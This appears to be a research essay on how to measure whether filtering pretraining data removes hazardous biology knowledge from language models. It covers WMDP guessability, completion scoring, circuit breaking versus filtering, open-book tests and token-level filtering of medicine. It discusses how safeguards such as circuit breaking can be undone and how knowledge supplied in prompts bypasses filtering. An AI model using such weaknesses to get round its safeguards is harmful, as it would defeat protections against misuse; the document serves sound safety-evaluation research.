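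A filtered model's score has to be compared with the unfiltered model's. If Chen and colleagues had removed every page about cricket instead, the resulting model would probably have scored about 34% on WMDP, which would look safe to anyone who hadn't seen the unfiltered model's score. The closer the unfiltered model is to chance, the harder it is to tell a good filter from a bad one. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) didn't use WMDP in *Beyond Data Filtering* because they considered their models, the largest of which had 254 million parameters, too small for it to give meaningful results. Rathi and Radford had the same problem with medical questions.

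### Stronger models, more questions and graded scores

The most direct remedy is to train a model that scores further above chance before filtering. Suppose researchers want to tell apart two filters that differ by a tenth in the share of above-chance accuracy the model keeps. With an unfiltered score of 33.7%, the difference is 0.87 points, and detecting it takes about 11,000 questions by Wang's rule. With an unfiltered score of 50%, roughly what O'Brien and colleagues reached on the biology questions, the difference is 2.5 points and about 1,500 questions are enough. The drawback is the cost of training, since researchers have to train another model for every filter they want to compare.

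Writing more questions is a slower way to reduce sampling error, since halving it takes four times as many questions. Adding poor questions can even make a test worse. Heineman and colleagues found that 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects, chosen for how clearly they separated models, gave a better signal than the full exam. For WMDP, dropping the questions that cover harmless knowledge or test a skill might help more than adding new ones.

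Graded scores capture more information from each question than marking it right or wrong. If a model gives the correct letter a probability of 29% and a wrong letter 30%, it scores zero under ordinary accuracy, the same as if it had given the correct letter 1%. Miller recommends using the probability of the correct letter as the score where possible, and in one worked example this cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by two thirds. Scoring by probability doesn't help with a model that can't use the letters at all.

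That problem disappears if the test measures how well the model predicts the text of the correct answer. Heineman and colleagues measured this in bits per byte, the negative log probability the model assigns to the correct answer divided by the answer's length. They tested whether small models rank training datasets in the same order as larger ones, which is close to what a comparison of filters requires, since every filter produces a different dataset. On AGI Eval, a collection of exam questions, models with 150 million parameters put 59% of pairs of datasets in the same order as models with a billion parameters when scored by accuracy, compared with 50% expected by chance. When scored by bits per byte, they put 88% of pairs in the same order.

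The effect of filtering can also be measured without questions. Shilov and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia and measured their loss, the average error in predicting each successive word, on biology articles held back from training. One filter removed only biology articles, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The stricter filter made the model worse at predicting the biology articles, and the difference was clear in a model they had judged too small for WMDP.

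Loss is hard to interpret on its own, so *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) converts it into a compute ratio, the share of the unfiltered model's training compute needed to match the filtered model's final loss on the subject. A ratio of 0.5 means that the filtered model predicts the subject as well as the unfiltered one did halfway through training. Unlike accuracy, the ratio has no chance level to subtract, and the paper uses it on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

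However, these measures are less directly related to what a developer wants to know. A model may predict virology papers badly because it has never seen their vocabulary or citation style, yet still know some of the facts in plainer words. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the work by Roland and colleagues, acknowledges that the tests measured next-word prediction, not performance on real tasks. Researchers with a weak model have to choose between these precise but indirect measures and multiple-choice accuracy, which is slightly more direct but very imprecise.

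The small difference that Chen and colleagues measured may still be real, and it has some outside support. Kyle O'Brien, *Deep Ignorance*'s first author, described the results as similar to that paper's. In both experiments, filtering lowered the score on hazardous knowledge without damaging performance elsewhere, but the effects differed in size. O'Brien and colleagues' filters brought the biology score close to chance, while Chen and colleagues' filter removed about a third of the above-chance accuracy.

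A small effect on a weak model could also become a large one on a strong model. If filtering still left two thirds of the accuracy above chance, a model that would have scored 70% would score 55%. It is uncertain whether that share would stay the same. Roland and colleagues found that larger filtered models fell further behind their unfiltered counterparts on virology, although they still did better in absolute terms than smaller filtered models. But those filters worked from accurate labels. A real classifier always misses some documents, and Shilov and colleagues expect this to make filtering less effective on larger models, which need fewer examples to learn something and so could learn more from the same missed documents.

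## The Deep Ignorance models: answering without the question

In Anthropic's experiment, the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, which left little room for a filter to show an effect. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model until it passed 50% on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, and it finished at 52.79%, almost 28 points above chance. But a test taker can often pick the right option on these questions without knowing the answer, and sometimes without even reading the question, so some of those 28 points may have little to do with hazardous knowledge.

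### Three models and two filters

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion were for annealing, a final phase of training on selected text. Half of that text was also web pages, and the rest was mainly research papers, Wikipedia articles, and questions and instructions with their answers. To raise the unfiltered model's WMDP score, O'Brien and colleagues included more science than the makers of OLMo 2, another open model, had used, which also gave the filters more to remove. A model trained only on web pages would probably have learned less hazardous material, so the same filter would have had a smaller effect.

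The main comparison is between one unfiltered model and two filtered ones. The strong filter removed every document with at least two terms from the blocklist, which came to 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the annealing phase. The weak filter did the same in the first phase, but in the annealing phase a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and cleared many of them, so the filter removed only 4.96%. The two filtered models therefore differ only in the last eleventh of their training, when the weak-filter model trained on more biology because O'Brien and colleagues filled the gaps with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared.

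The weak filter removed harmless documents, including a news item about oil prices during the pandemic and a Wikipedia article about a cancelled college basketball tournament.

### What ruling out options does to a score

Someone who rules out one wrong option out of four and guesses among the rest is right 33% of the time. Ruling out two raises this to 50%.

The know-or-guess formula can allow for elimination if *g* stands for the success rate on questions whose answers the model doesn't know:

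accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *g*

As before, *k* is the share of questions that the model answers from knowledge. The value of *g* is 0.25 for a model that guesses blindly and 0.33 for one that can always rule out one option.

Elimination also distorts the share of above-chance accuracy that a model keeps after filtering. Suppose an unfiltered model knows 40% of the answers and can rule out one option on every other question. It scores 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 60%. A perfect filter removes all knowledge of the answers, but the filtered model can still rule out one option on every question, so it scores 33%. After subtracting the 25% expected by chance from both scores, the share kept is 8.3/35, or 24%, even though the filtered model knows none of the answers.

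### Right answers from the options alone

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. This is higher than the scores of both their filtered models, which were given the questions as well as the options. Correct options tend to be longer, probably because an expert has to qualify them until they are strictly true, while wrong options don't need those qualifications. Under the know-or-guess formula, a person who looked only at the length of the options would be counted as knowing 28% of the answers.

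They then ran an options-only test, which shows a model the answer options but not the question, on three larger models.

| Model | Score without the question |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.67% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.38% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 50.12% |

Llama 3.3 did slightly better without the questions than the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model did with them. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised WMDP, because its reported training data end in December 2023, before the test came out in March 2024.

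All three models picked the right option on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If they had been guessing blindly and independently, they would have agreed on the right answer about 20 times (1,273/64). A fairer comparison allows for their actual accuracies. Three unrelated models with those scores would all be right on about 179 questions:

0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501 × 1,273 ≈ 179

The actual figure is more than twice that, so the models tend to answer the same questions correctly. Those options contain some clue to the right answer that all three models can use.

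O'Brien and colleagues set these 405 guessable questions aside and used the other 868 as a stricter test. The stricter test still contains clues, because a question stayed in if even one of the three models got it wrong. With the 405 subtracted from each model's total correct answers, Llama 3.3 still picked the right option on 34% of the 868, Llama 4 Scout on 29% and OLMo 2 on 27%. These figures probably understate the remaining clues, since the selection removed every question that all three models got right, even by luck.

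### What the filters changed

| Questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter | Share kept, strong filter | Share kept, weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% | 54% | 58% |
| 405 guessable | 73.33% | 49.14% | 56.79% | 50% | 66% |
| 868 remaining | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% | 53% | 49% |

The last two columns give the share of above-chance accuracy kept.

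Filtering clearly lowered the scores. On the 868 remaining questions, the strong filter lowered the model's score by 8.5 points, more than three times the standard error of the difference even if the two scores are treated as independent. The size of the effect is less certain, because the 95% range for the share kept on those questions runs from about a third to almost three quarters.

O'Brien and colleagues write that filtering can bring WMDP performance close to chance. That is true when the model doesn't see the answer options, but on multiple-choice questions the filtered models kept about half of their above-chance accuracy. Chen and colleagues' filtered model kept about two thirds, so by this measure the results of the two experiments are closer than their descriptions suggest.

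The scores don't show which filter is better. The strong-filter model scored 1.25 points lower on the full set and 0.81 points higher on the 868 remaining questions. The second difference is seven questions, and each score has a standard error of 1.6 points. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models with the other two combinations of the filters, for example with the classifier reviewing flagged documents in the first phase but not the second. The four filtered models scored between 33.99% and 36.75% on the 868 questions. Dropping the classifier should make a filter stricter in both phases of training, yet the models with the stricter annealing filter scored slightly higher in both comparisons, most likely by chance.

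The figures also vary a little within the paper. The strong-filter model's scores on the two subsets imply 39.3% on the full set instead of 39.91%, which would lower its share kept from 54% to 51%. Elsewhere, its score on the 868 questions is 35.37%, and the unfiltered model's ranges from 42.97% to 43.55%. Each gap amounts to a few questions and doesn't affect the main result, but the gaps are about as large as the difference between the two filters.

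The two filters seem to differ on the guessable questions. The weak-filter model got 31 more of the 405 right, a gap of 7.7 points, which is two to three times its standard error. It had seen more general biology in the annealing phase, which may have made it better at spotting implausible options. If so, comparing the filters on guessable questions alone would measure that skill along with any hazardous knowledge.

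### Practice with the exam format

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered model scored lower only because it had seen fewer exam-style pages. They gave the unfiltered and weak-filter models extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from the training portion of MMLU. They ran the blocklist over these documents first so that the extra training wouldn't teach hazardous biology.

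| | Before practice | After practice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.55% | 45.62% | +2.07 points |
| Weak filter | 33.87% | 35.83% | +1.96 points |

Both models gained about two points on the 868 questions, so the gap between them stayed just under ten points. If the format had lowered the filtered model's score, that model should have gained more than the other. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that its lower score is most likely due to real ignorance. They think extra practice made little difference because the annealing data already included 8.4 billion tokens from Flan, a collection of tasks with answers, many of them multiple choice.

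The check is less convincing because both models scored two to three points lower on MMLU after practising on its training questions. The practice may therefore have taught them little about taking tests, which would make it a weak way to detect a lack of test skill. The check is still good evidence against a large difference in familiarity between the two models. It can't measure how much both of them rely on elimination, since that would raise both scores.

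### When choosing from the options takes knowledge

Setting the guessable questions aside makes sense if models get them right through tricks such as picking the longest option. But choosing well without the question can also take knowledge. Suppose a test taker sees only these options:

- (A) Drones have no sting.
- (B) Worker bees are male.
- (C) Queens live for six weeks.
- (D) Honeybees spend the winter alone.

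Anyone who knows about bees will pick A without seeing the question, because it is the only true statement. The question might have been why a beekeeper can safely pick up a drone. A model that did well on such options would be showing the kind of knowledge the test is meant to measure.

It is hard to tell from the guessable questions whether a model gets them right through knowledge, the length of the options or both. O'Brien and colleagues print four of these questions. A model with a good grasp of virology could probably reject some of the wrong options as false or unlikely, but in three of the four the correct option is also the longest, twice by only two characters.

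Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, studied how models answer multiple-choice items without seeing the question. They tested four open models on three general benchmarks, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the model beat a rule that always picks the most common answer letter. They then tested three explanations for this result.

The first possible explanation was that the models had memorised the tests. Balepur and colleagues showed them each question with four identical copies of the correct answer, so that only a model that had memorised the right letter could do better than guessing. They also tried blanking the options and removing them. The models beat the baseline only once, and by very little, so memorisation was probably not the main explanation.

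The second explanation was that some options look right on their own, perhaps because of their wording. To test this, Balepur and colleagues showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. They scored the answers by elimination, so a model that accepted two options, one of them correct, got half a point, and a model that rejected all four got a quarter. On two of the three benchmarks, including MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they must have been comparing the options as well as judging each one separately. On the third benchmark, two of the models did better with one option at a time.

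The third explanation was that a model can infer the question from the options. A list such as smoke, ice water, loud music and a bright lamp suggests a question about calming or disturbing something. Balepur and colleagues had the models write a question to fit the options and then answer it. They read 50 cases in which Llama 2 had reached the correct answer this way. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the question Llama 2 had written, and 42% of those questions (about 18) meant the same as the original. When Llama 2 chose a wrong option, its question never matched the original. Reconstructing the question explains only some of the success, and Balepur and colleagues attribute the rest to surface clues. They advise against dismissing a good options-only score entirely.

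Their benchmarks cover school science, general knowledge and common sense, so the mixture could be different for specialised biology. The filtered models provide some evidence on this. The strong filter lowered the score on the guessable questions from 73% to 49%, and the model kept about the same share of its above-chance accuracy there as on the remaining questions. Filtering removes knowledge but doesn't stop a model from noticing which option is longest, so it should have made little difference if the models answered the guessable questions mainly from such clues. Much of what the unfiltered model used on those questions was therefore probably knowledge that the filter removed.

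This doesn't mean that the 405 guessable questions are as good as the others. A model that sees the question could know the answer to many that other models can guess from the options alone, and filtering would remove those answers too. The guessable questions may also be easier. O'Brien and colleagues tested six other open models of four to eight billion parameters, and each scored 24 to 32 points higher on the guessable questions than on the rest. Either clues in the options or better-known facts could explain this gap.

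Including the guessable questions makes little difference to the comparison between the unfiltered and the strong-filter model, since the share kept is about half either way. It matters more when a developer wants an absolute measure of a model's hazardous biology knowledge, because it raises the unfiltered model's score by nearly ten points.

### What the remaining 34% could be

The two filtered models scored about 34% on the 868 remaining questions, nine points above chance. How much knowledge that represents depends on how well the models can guess when they don't know the answer. The following table shows results from the extended formula, on the assumption that filtering doesn't change this ability.

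| Success rate when the answer is unknown | Answers known, unfiltered | Answers known, strong filter | Answers known, weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (blind guessing) | 24% | 13% | 12% |
| 30% | 19% | 7% | 6% |
| 33% (one option ruled out) | 15% | 2% | 1% |

If the models guess blindly when they don't know an answer, the filtered models still know about half as many answers as the unfiltered one, but if all the models can rule out one option per question, the filters removed nearly all of that knowledge. The scores fit both assumptions equally well. The true success rate of guesses can't be much above 34%, at least for the filtered models, because their scores would then be higher than they are.

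Some of the nine points may be hazardous knowledge that got past the filters. A document with only one blocklisted term stayed in the training data, and so did hazardous text that used none of the terms. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how much the filters missed in the real training data, because labelling enough documents would have been too much work. They argue instead that the filters must have caught enough, since the WMDP scores fell so far. That is a reasonable rough check, but because it relies on the score to judge the filters, it can't also be used to interpret the score.

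General biology is another possible source. The filtered models still trained on much ordinary science, and their overall MMLU scores fell by less than two points. A model that knows how cells and viruses work in general can reject some wrong answers to a specialised question and may work out a few right ones. Most developers would want to keep this knowledge, so they wouldn't count correct answers that come from it as a failure of the filter. Those answers still matter to someone estimating risk, because an attacker could use the same general knowledge.

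Test skill could account for the rest, and O'Brien and colleagues report two experiments that support this explanation. In the first, they altered the models' internal signals during prompt processing, adjusting the alteration until the models answered 32 practice questions correctly. The same alteration then raised scores on other multiple-choice questions. Thirty-two questions can't teach a model the facts behind hundreds of others, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the alteration strengthened some general method for answering multiple-choice questions. It did not work when the options were hidden, as it should have if it had brought out knowledge that the models had but weren't using.

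In the second experiment, O'Brien and colleagues tried to make a filtered model even less knowledgeable by teaching it false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the research papers that Li and colleagues had published with WMDP. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other replaced the technical content with garbled school biology. They added these documents to the annealing data of models trained with the strong filter. They expected lower scores, but the scores often went up. They suggest that the false papers made the models more attuned to biology in general, and so better at exploiting clues in the answer options.

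If that is right, a model's score can rise even if it learns no correct hazardous facts. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Claude was instructed to leave common biological knowledge intact in the first version. Some of the improvement could have come from true statements that remained after the rewriting.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is slightly larger than the filtered models but was trained on far more text, got 65% of the 868 questions right, so the questions are not simply too hard for models of this size. The filtered models' low scores therefore reflect something they lack, even if the part above chance is hard to interpret.

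Testing the filtered models on the answer options alone would help explain why they score about 34% on the 868 questions. O'Brien and colleagues used other models to find the guessable questions, but they have released their own models, so anyone could run this test. If a filtered model still scored about 34% without seeing the questions, it could reach that score without knowing what they ask. If its score fell to 25%, which is chance, the model must be using the questions, which would point to leftover hazardous knowledge or general biology. Running the same test on the unfiltered model would show how much filtering had reduced the model's ability to guess from the options.

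## The Deep Ignorance models scored without options and with the source text

The filtered models' 34% on the stricter multiple-choice test could come from leftover hazardous knowledge, general biology or skill at ruling out options. Two more tests that O'Brien and colleagues ran on the same models help narrow down the source. In the first, the model never sees the options together, so it can't eliminate any. In the second, it sees the options along with a passage that contains the answer.

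### How completion scoring works

For completion scoring, O'Brien and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to each option as a continuation of the question, and adjusted it for length. In lecture slides on testing language models, Lambert calls scoring by probability the standard for base models.

The model gives each word of an option a probability, based on everything before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole option. The length adjustment averages their logarithms instead:

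score = (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here is how the calculation might go for the question of what a beekeeper uses to calm a hive, with invented probabilities and length counted in whole words:

| Option | Probability of each word | Whole option | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| smoke | 0.10 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| ice water | 0.01, 0.5 | 0.005 | −2.65 |
| loud music | 0.002, 0.6 | 0.0012 | −3.36 |
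| a bright lamp | 0.15, 0.004, 0.05 | 0.00003 | −3.47 |

The score closest to zero wins, so this model gets the question right. If it had given "smoke" a probability of 0.06, the score would have been −2.81 and "ice water" would have won, even though "smoke" would have been twelve times as probable. The word "water" is easy to predict after "ice", which raises the average for "ice water". Without the adjustment, long answers would nearly always lose, so scoring with or without it introduces some bias.

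The wording of an answer can also hide a model's knowledge. A model that can explain how beekeepers calm a hive might still give the bare word "smoke" a low probability because it gives a higher one to a phrase like "a few puffs from a smoker".

### The 197 questions that need their options

O'Brien and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 check the 1,273 biology questions for any that depend on the list of options. It flagged 197, leaving 1,076. Some of the flagged questions have an option that refers to other options, such as "both A and C", and others ask for the best or worst item on the list. For example, a question might ask which of four things would harm a bee colony most, where the right answer is a leaking roof because the other three are trivial. A beekeeper who didn't see the list would correctly say mites or starvation.

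The 1,076 questions are a different selection from the 868 in the stricter multiple-choice test. They include at least 208 of the 405 questions whose answers other models could guess from the options alone, because only 197 questions were dropped. A difference between the two scores therefore reflects both the change of format and the change of questions. Scoring the same questions in both formats would separate the two effects.

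### Filtered models at chance

The *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* page, which the research group EleutherAI released with the models, lists both scores for 15 of the 18 versions. One version used a lenient filter, which removed a document only if the classifier gave it a probability above 50% of being hazardous. The ordinary classifier filter used a threshold of about 1%. The multiple-choice scores below differ slightly from those in the previous section because the paper reports more than one set.

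| Model | Multiple choice (868) | Completion (1,076) | Share kept, multiple choice | Share kept, completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | – | – |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 58% | −5% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 50% | 16% |
| Classifier in both phases | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57% | 7% |
| Classifier in first phase only | 36.75% | 25.19% | 65% | 2% |
| Lenient classifier in both phases | 38.02% | 29.37% | 72% | 39% |

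With the options hidden, the first four filtered models all scored within sampling error of 25%. The strong filter lowered the completion score by 11.9 points, about six times the standard error of the difference. This result is the basis for the claim that filtering can bring WMDP performance close to chance.

The lenient filter removed 0.94% of the web pages in the first phase and 2.02% of the documents in the annealing phase, but it cut the above-chance part of the completion score by about 60%. The model seems to have learned most of what this test measures from a small share of the documents.

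However, a score at chance doesn't prove that a filtered model has no hazardous knowledge left. The unfiltered model was only 11 points above chance, so there was little room for differences to show. The 95% range for the weak-filter model runs up to about 29%, so it could have kept almost 40% of the unfiltered model's above-chance accuracy, and the strong-filter model could have kept just under 20%. Completion scoring is also no better than multiple choice at ranking filters. By Wang's rule of thumb, two filters would have to differ by about 2.7 points to be told apart, which is a quarter of the available range, compared with a little under a fifth on the 868 multiple-choice questions.

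A model with no relevant knowledge may also not score exactly 25%, because it still assigns higher probability to some phrases than others. Correct WMDP answers tend to be long, and averaging can favour long phrases that end predictably, which would push the score above 25%. If correct answers also contain rarer technical terms, that would push it below. Filtering could add another bias, because a model trained on few examples of a technical term will assign it a low probability even if it has learned the same fact in plainer words. The correction that Qian and colleagues describe, which subtracts the probability of each answer without the question, would remove much of the bias. It would also serve as the completion version of an options-only test.

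### What completion scoring says about the 34%

Without the options, the filtered models' scores give no clear evidence that they have learned the answers, so much of their extra nine points or so on multiple choice probably comes from ruling out wrong options. Partial knowledge could also contribute. Many people who couldn't name the substance bees use to seal gaps would pick out "propolis" from a list. That kind of knowledge raises a multiple-choice score but may leave a completion score at chance, and it could help an attacker who already has a few candidate methods choose the best one.

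The unfiltered model's scores before and after annealing, the final phase of training, also suggest that skill at taking tests raises the multiple-choice score. According to EleutherAI, the model scored 38.25% on multiple choice before annealing, when it had trained only on web pages, and 42.97% afterward. Its completion score hardly moved, from 36.06% to 36.34%. If the extra science in the annealing data had taught the model many new answers, both scores should have risen. The multiple-choice exercises in the same data may have raised the multiple-choice score more than the science did.

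This fits the earlier finding that some tampering raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but not their completion scores. O'Brien and colleagues also attributed that result to test-taking skill.

### The same fall in other open models

O'Brien and colleagues also gave both tests to six open models that other developers had trained on far more data.

| Model | All 1,273 questions, with options | Completion | Fall in points |
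|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 46.28% | 26.15 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.60% | 49.81% | 19.79 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.32% | 42.94% | 24.38 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 66.38% | 45.35% | 21.03 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 63.86% | 38.10% | 25.76 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.04% | 36.15% | 24.89 |
| Unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model | 52.79% | 36.34% | 16.45 |

The know-or-guess formula estimates Llama 3.1's knowledge at 63% of the answers from the first score and 28% from the second. The first figure is probably too high because it counts answers the model reached by elimination. The second is probably too low because it misses answers the model would have worded differently. The true figure is likely between them, a wide range for a test that developers might use to decide whether a model is safe to release.

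The format can also change how two models compare. Gemma 3 4B scores eight points higher than the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model with the answer options, and the two are level without them. These scores don't show whether Gemma is simply better at multiple choice, or has learned more biology but is worse at predicting how WMDP's writers phrased it.

### Filtering and circuit breaking change places

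O'Brien and colleagues compared their filters with circuit breaking, a safeguard that adjusts a model after training so that its internal processing becomes scrambled when a dangerous subject comes up. A second version adds latent adversarial training, in which the researchers disturb the model's internal signals to bring out the unwanted behaviour and train the model not to produce it even then.

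| Safeguard | Multiple choice | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% |
| Circuit breaking | 29.49% | 29.09% |
| Circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.42% | 24.44% |
| Strong filter and circuit breaking | 25.00% | 26.12% |

Plain circuit breaking looks better than the strong filter by almost six points on multiple choice, but worse by almost five on completion. Both gaps are more than twice their standard error, so a developer choosing between the two safeguards would reach opposite conclusions depending on the test. With adversarial training added, circuit breaking still looks better on multiple choice but ties with the strong filter on completion, so the reversal is clear only for the plain version.

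One possible reason is that a multiple-choice prompt adds four technical options to the question, which gives the circuit breaker more dangerous-looking text to react to. A filtered model has no circuit breaker to trigger. It lacks the knowledge, but it can use the options to reason about the answer.

Of the two models that tied at 24.44%, one never saw most of the hazardous text, while the other learned from all of it before circuit breaking disrupted its use of that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking is much easier to undo than filtering, a difference the score does not measure.

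Adding circuit breaking to the strong filter lowered the multiple-choice score to exactly 25%. The combination also lowered the model's MMLU score by almost four points and its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by almost eight. Circuit breaking may therefore have removed general biology knowledge or test skill that the filtered model had been relying on, so the drop doesn't show that the last ten points came from hazardous knowledge.

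### Asking again with the abstract in the prompt

Completion scoring, like ordinary multiple choice, is a closed-book test, so a model has to rely on what it learned in training. To see how models perform when given the missing knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a four-option question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the biology paper collection published with WMDP. The models answered every question twice, once without the abstract and once with it.

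Claude was instructed not to make the correct answer the longest, a flaw that lets a person score 46% on WMDP by looking only at length. Without the abstracts, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model scored close to chance on the new questions. This is more evidence that its 34% on WMDP came partly from clues in the options. The comparison is imperfect because the new questions may be harder. The filter's list of blocked terms also came from the same collection of papers as the questions, so it probably fits them unusually well.

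With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered model did much better and came close to the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a small gap remained because a model does best when it can combine a text with what it already knows. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking did badly even when the prompt contained the answer, so circuit breaking, unlike filtering, can stop a model from using information it is given.

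It is unclear how much understanding the open-book questions require. The paper describes them as trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, but Claude's instructions were to write challenging questions that need solid background knowledge. Suppose an abstract reports that a mite treatment works best when a colony has no brood (eggs and larvae). Any competent reader could then say when the treatment works best, but telling a beekeeper in Denmark which month to apply it also requires knowing when Danish colonies stop raising brood. The filtered model's success shows that it can do the first kind of task. Filtering might still make the second kind harder, and testing that would require questions whose answers depend on both the passage and something it leaves out.

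A low closed-book score is therefore a poor guide to what a user can learn from a model that can search. It is more informative when the model runs offline or the knowledge isn't easy to find. The open-book test is also easier than a real search. O'Brien and colleagues compare it to a search engine that always returns the right passage and nothing misleading. A real user has to know what to look for, and a filtered model may be worse at suggesting it.

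O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can still read hazardous material. This is a weakness, but a company that runs a filtered model on its own servers could use it by giving vetted biologists a version connected to a database of sensitive papers and withholding the database from everyone else.

### Would expert-built tests give a different answer?

The same problem came up in early 2026, when members of an online forum discussed a statement on X by Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic. Wei had explained why the company decided that filtering was not the right fit for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly related to such weapons had relatively small effects on models' abilities in those fields, and Wei expected this to become more of a problem as models do more of their own research with tools. Removing enough text to substantially reduce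 those abilities would probably have meant cutting a very broad range of biology and chemistry and doing serious harm to legitimate science.

A *Deep Ignorance* co-author replied. This was almost certainly O'Brien, because the reply mentions Geodesic Research, the lab O'Brien is building. The co-author asked whether Anthropic had measured those effects with textbook-like questions, such as WMDP and MMLU, or with agentic tests developed by experts, and whether the company had run the experiments at all or had extrapolated from simpler ones. They conceded that multiple-choice tests have many limitations, but pointed out that a simple filter had brought a model close to chance on WMDP while hardly changing its MMLU biology score.

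Wei's statement doesn't name any tests, so it is hard to know how far the two sides disagree. Some forum members contrasted the statement with the more positive report by Chen and colleagues, also from Anthropic, but the two may be compatible. A fall of 2.9 percentage points is both a 33% reduction relative to chance and a relatively small effect.

An agentic test could make a filter look either worse or better than a textbook test does. If the model has a search tool, it can look up much of what the filter removed, as in the open-book test, and the filter's effect may nearly vanish. Without one, errors compound over a long task, so a ten-point loss on separate questions can become a much larger loss on the whole task. If a model's accuracy on each of ten steps falls from 90% to 80%, its rate of completing all ten falls by more than two thirds, from 35% to 11%.

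Another forum member suggested that Wei's objection would apply even to a perfect filter. If a model can find dangerous knowledge by searching, the developer needs some other way to stop it from helping, which would make the filter unnecessary. This argument is strong when a company can monitor every conversation, but much weaker for models that people download and run themselves. As the reply noted, nobody is there to monitor those models, and users can easily remove the safety training. O'Brien has written elsewhere that filtering alone is not enough even for these models, because an attacker can put the missing knowledge in the prompt. A robust safeguard would also have to stop the model from reasoning about knowledge it is given.

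## Filtering out medicine: multiple choice against free-form answers

Completion scoring hides the options from the model, but a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of the questions right because the tester picks one of four answers for it. A model that has to write its own answer is almost never right by luck, so its score can fall nearly to zero. In January 2026, Rathi and Radford reported both kinds of test on models they had trained without filtering and with two different filtering methods. The two methods gave fairly similar results on the multiple-choice exams but very different results on the written answers.

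### Medicine in place of a dangerous subject

Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine instead of a real hazard, which let them print examples of their models' answers and use existing medical exams. Like weapons biology, medicine also borders on biology that the model should keep. They complain that existing tests of removal either need abilities that only large models have, as WMDP does, or check for isolated facts instead of a working ability. Even the medical tests gave no usable signal on their smaller models, so the results below come from models with 1.8 billion parameters.

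Medicine is more common in training data than a real hazard would be. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of the training documents as medical, whereas the lenient filter of O'Brien and colleagues removed about 1% of web pages. A model trained without medicine misses an everyday subject and much of its vocabulary, while one trained without weapons biology would still be trained on plenty of ordinary biology and could probably write fluently about it. The size of the effects in medicine is therefore a poor guide to how large a hazard filter's effects would be, although the comparison between multiple-choice and free-form tests may still apply.

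Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in the three exams they used as tests. It covers symptoms, treatments, physiology and viruses, but excludes psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and childcare. Their filters may therefore fit the exams better than they fit medicine as a whole. This affects the written test less because it uses different questions, but some health questions people ask probably fall outside the definition.

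### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or drop each document whole. Suppose the unwanted subject is beekeeping, and a travel article mentions that a beekeeper puffed smoke into a hive before opening it. The filter must either drop the article or let the model learn about the smoke. Rathi and Radford instead filter individual tokens, which would remove the remark about the smoke and keep the rest of the article.

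They tried two versions of the filter. Masking leaves the flagged words in the text for the model to read but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal takes the words out of the text.

Choosing which words to filter requires context, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford therefore built a classifier that reads the text on both sides of a word. It reached an F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.94 for their document classifier. The two figures come from different labelling tasks, so they don't show which filter will remove more knowledge.

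Many documents are only slightly medical. The token classifier found no medical tokens in 23% of documents, and it labeled more than 10% of the tokens as medical in another 37%. The remaining 40% contained a few scattered medical words, and a document filter would let most of those documents through. It would also remove a lot of non-medical text, because only about half the tokens in the documents it flagged were medical.

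### Three exams and a set of health questions

The multiple-choice questions came from MedMCQA (based on Indian medical entrance exams), MedQA-USMLE (based on the US medical licensing exam) and the medical subjects in MMLU. For written answers, Rathi and Radford used HealthSearchQA, a set of consumer health questions, such as how to tell a cold from Covid.

| Test | Training before the test | Score with no knowledge |
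|---|---|---|
| Three medical exams, with options | 122,000 examples, mostly multiple choice | About 25% |
| The same exams, completion scoring | None (base model) | About 25% |
| HealthSearchQA, written answers | 460,000 example conversations | Near zero, if the grader makes no errors |
| Alpaca, written answers to general instructions | The same conversations | Near zero, if the grader makes no errors |

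Claude Sonnet 4 graded each written answer yes or no on coherence, relevance and correctness. An answer counted as coherent if it was fluent English, even if it made no logical sense. It counted as relevant if it made any attempt to address the question, and as correct if it was factually true in isolation, even if it didn't answer the question.

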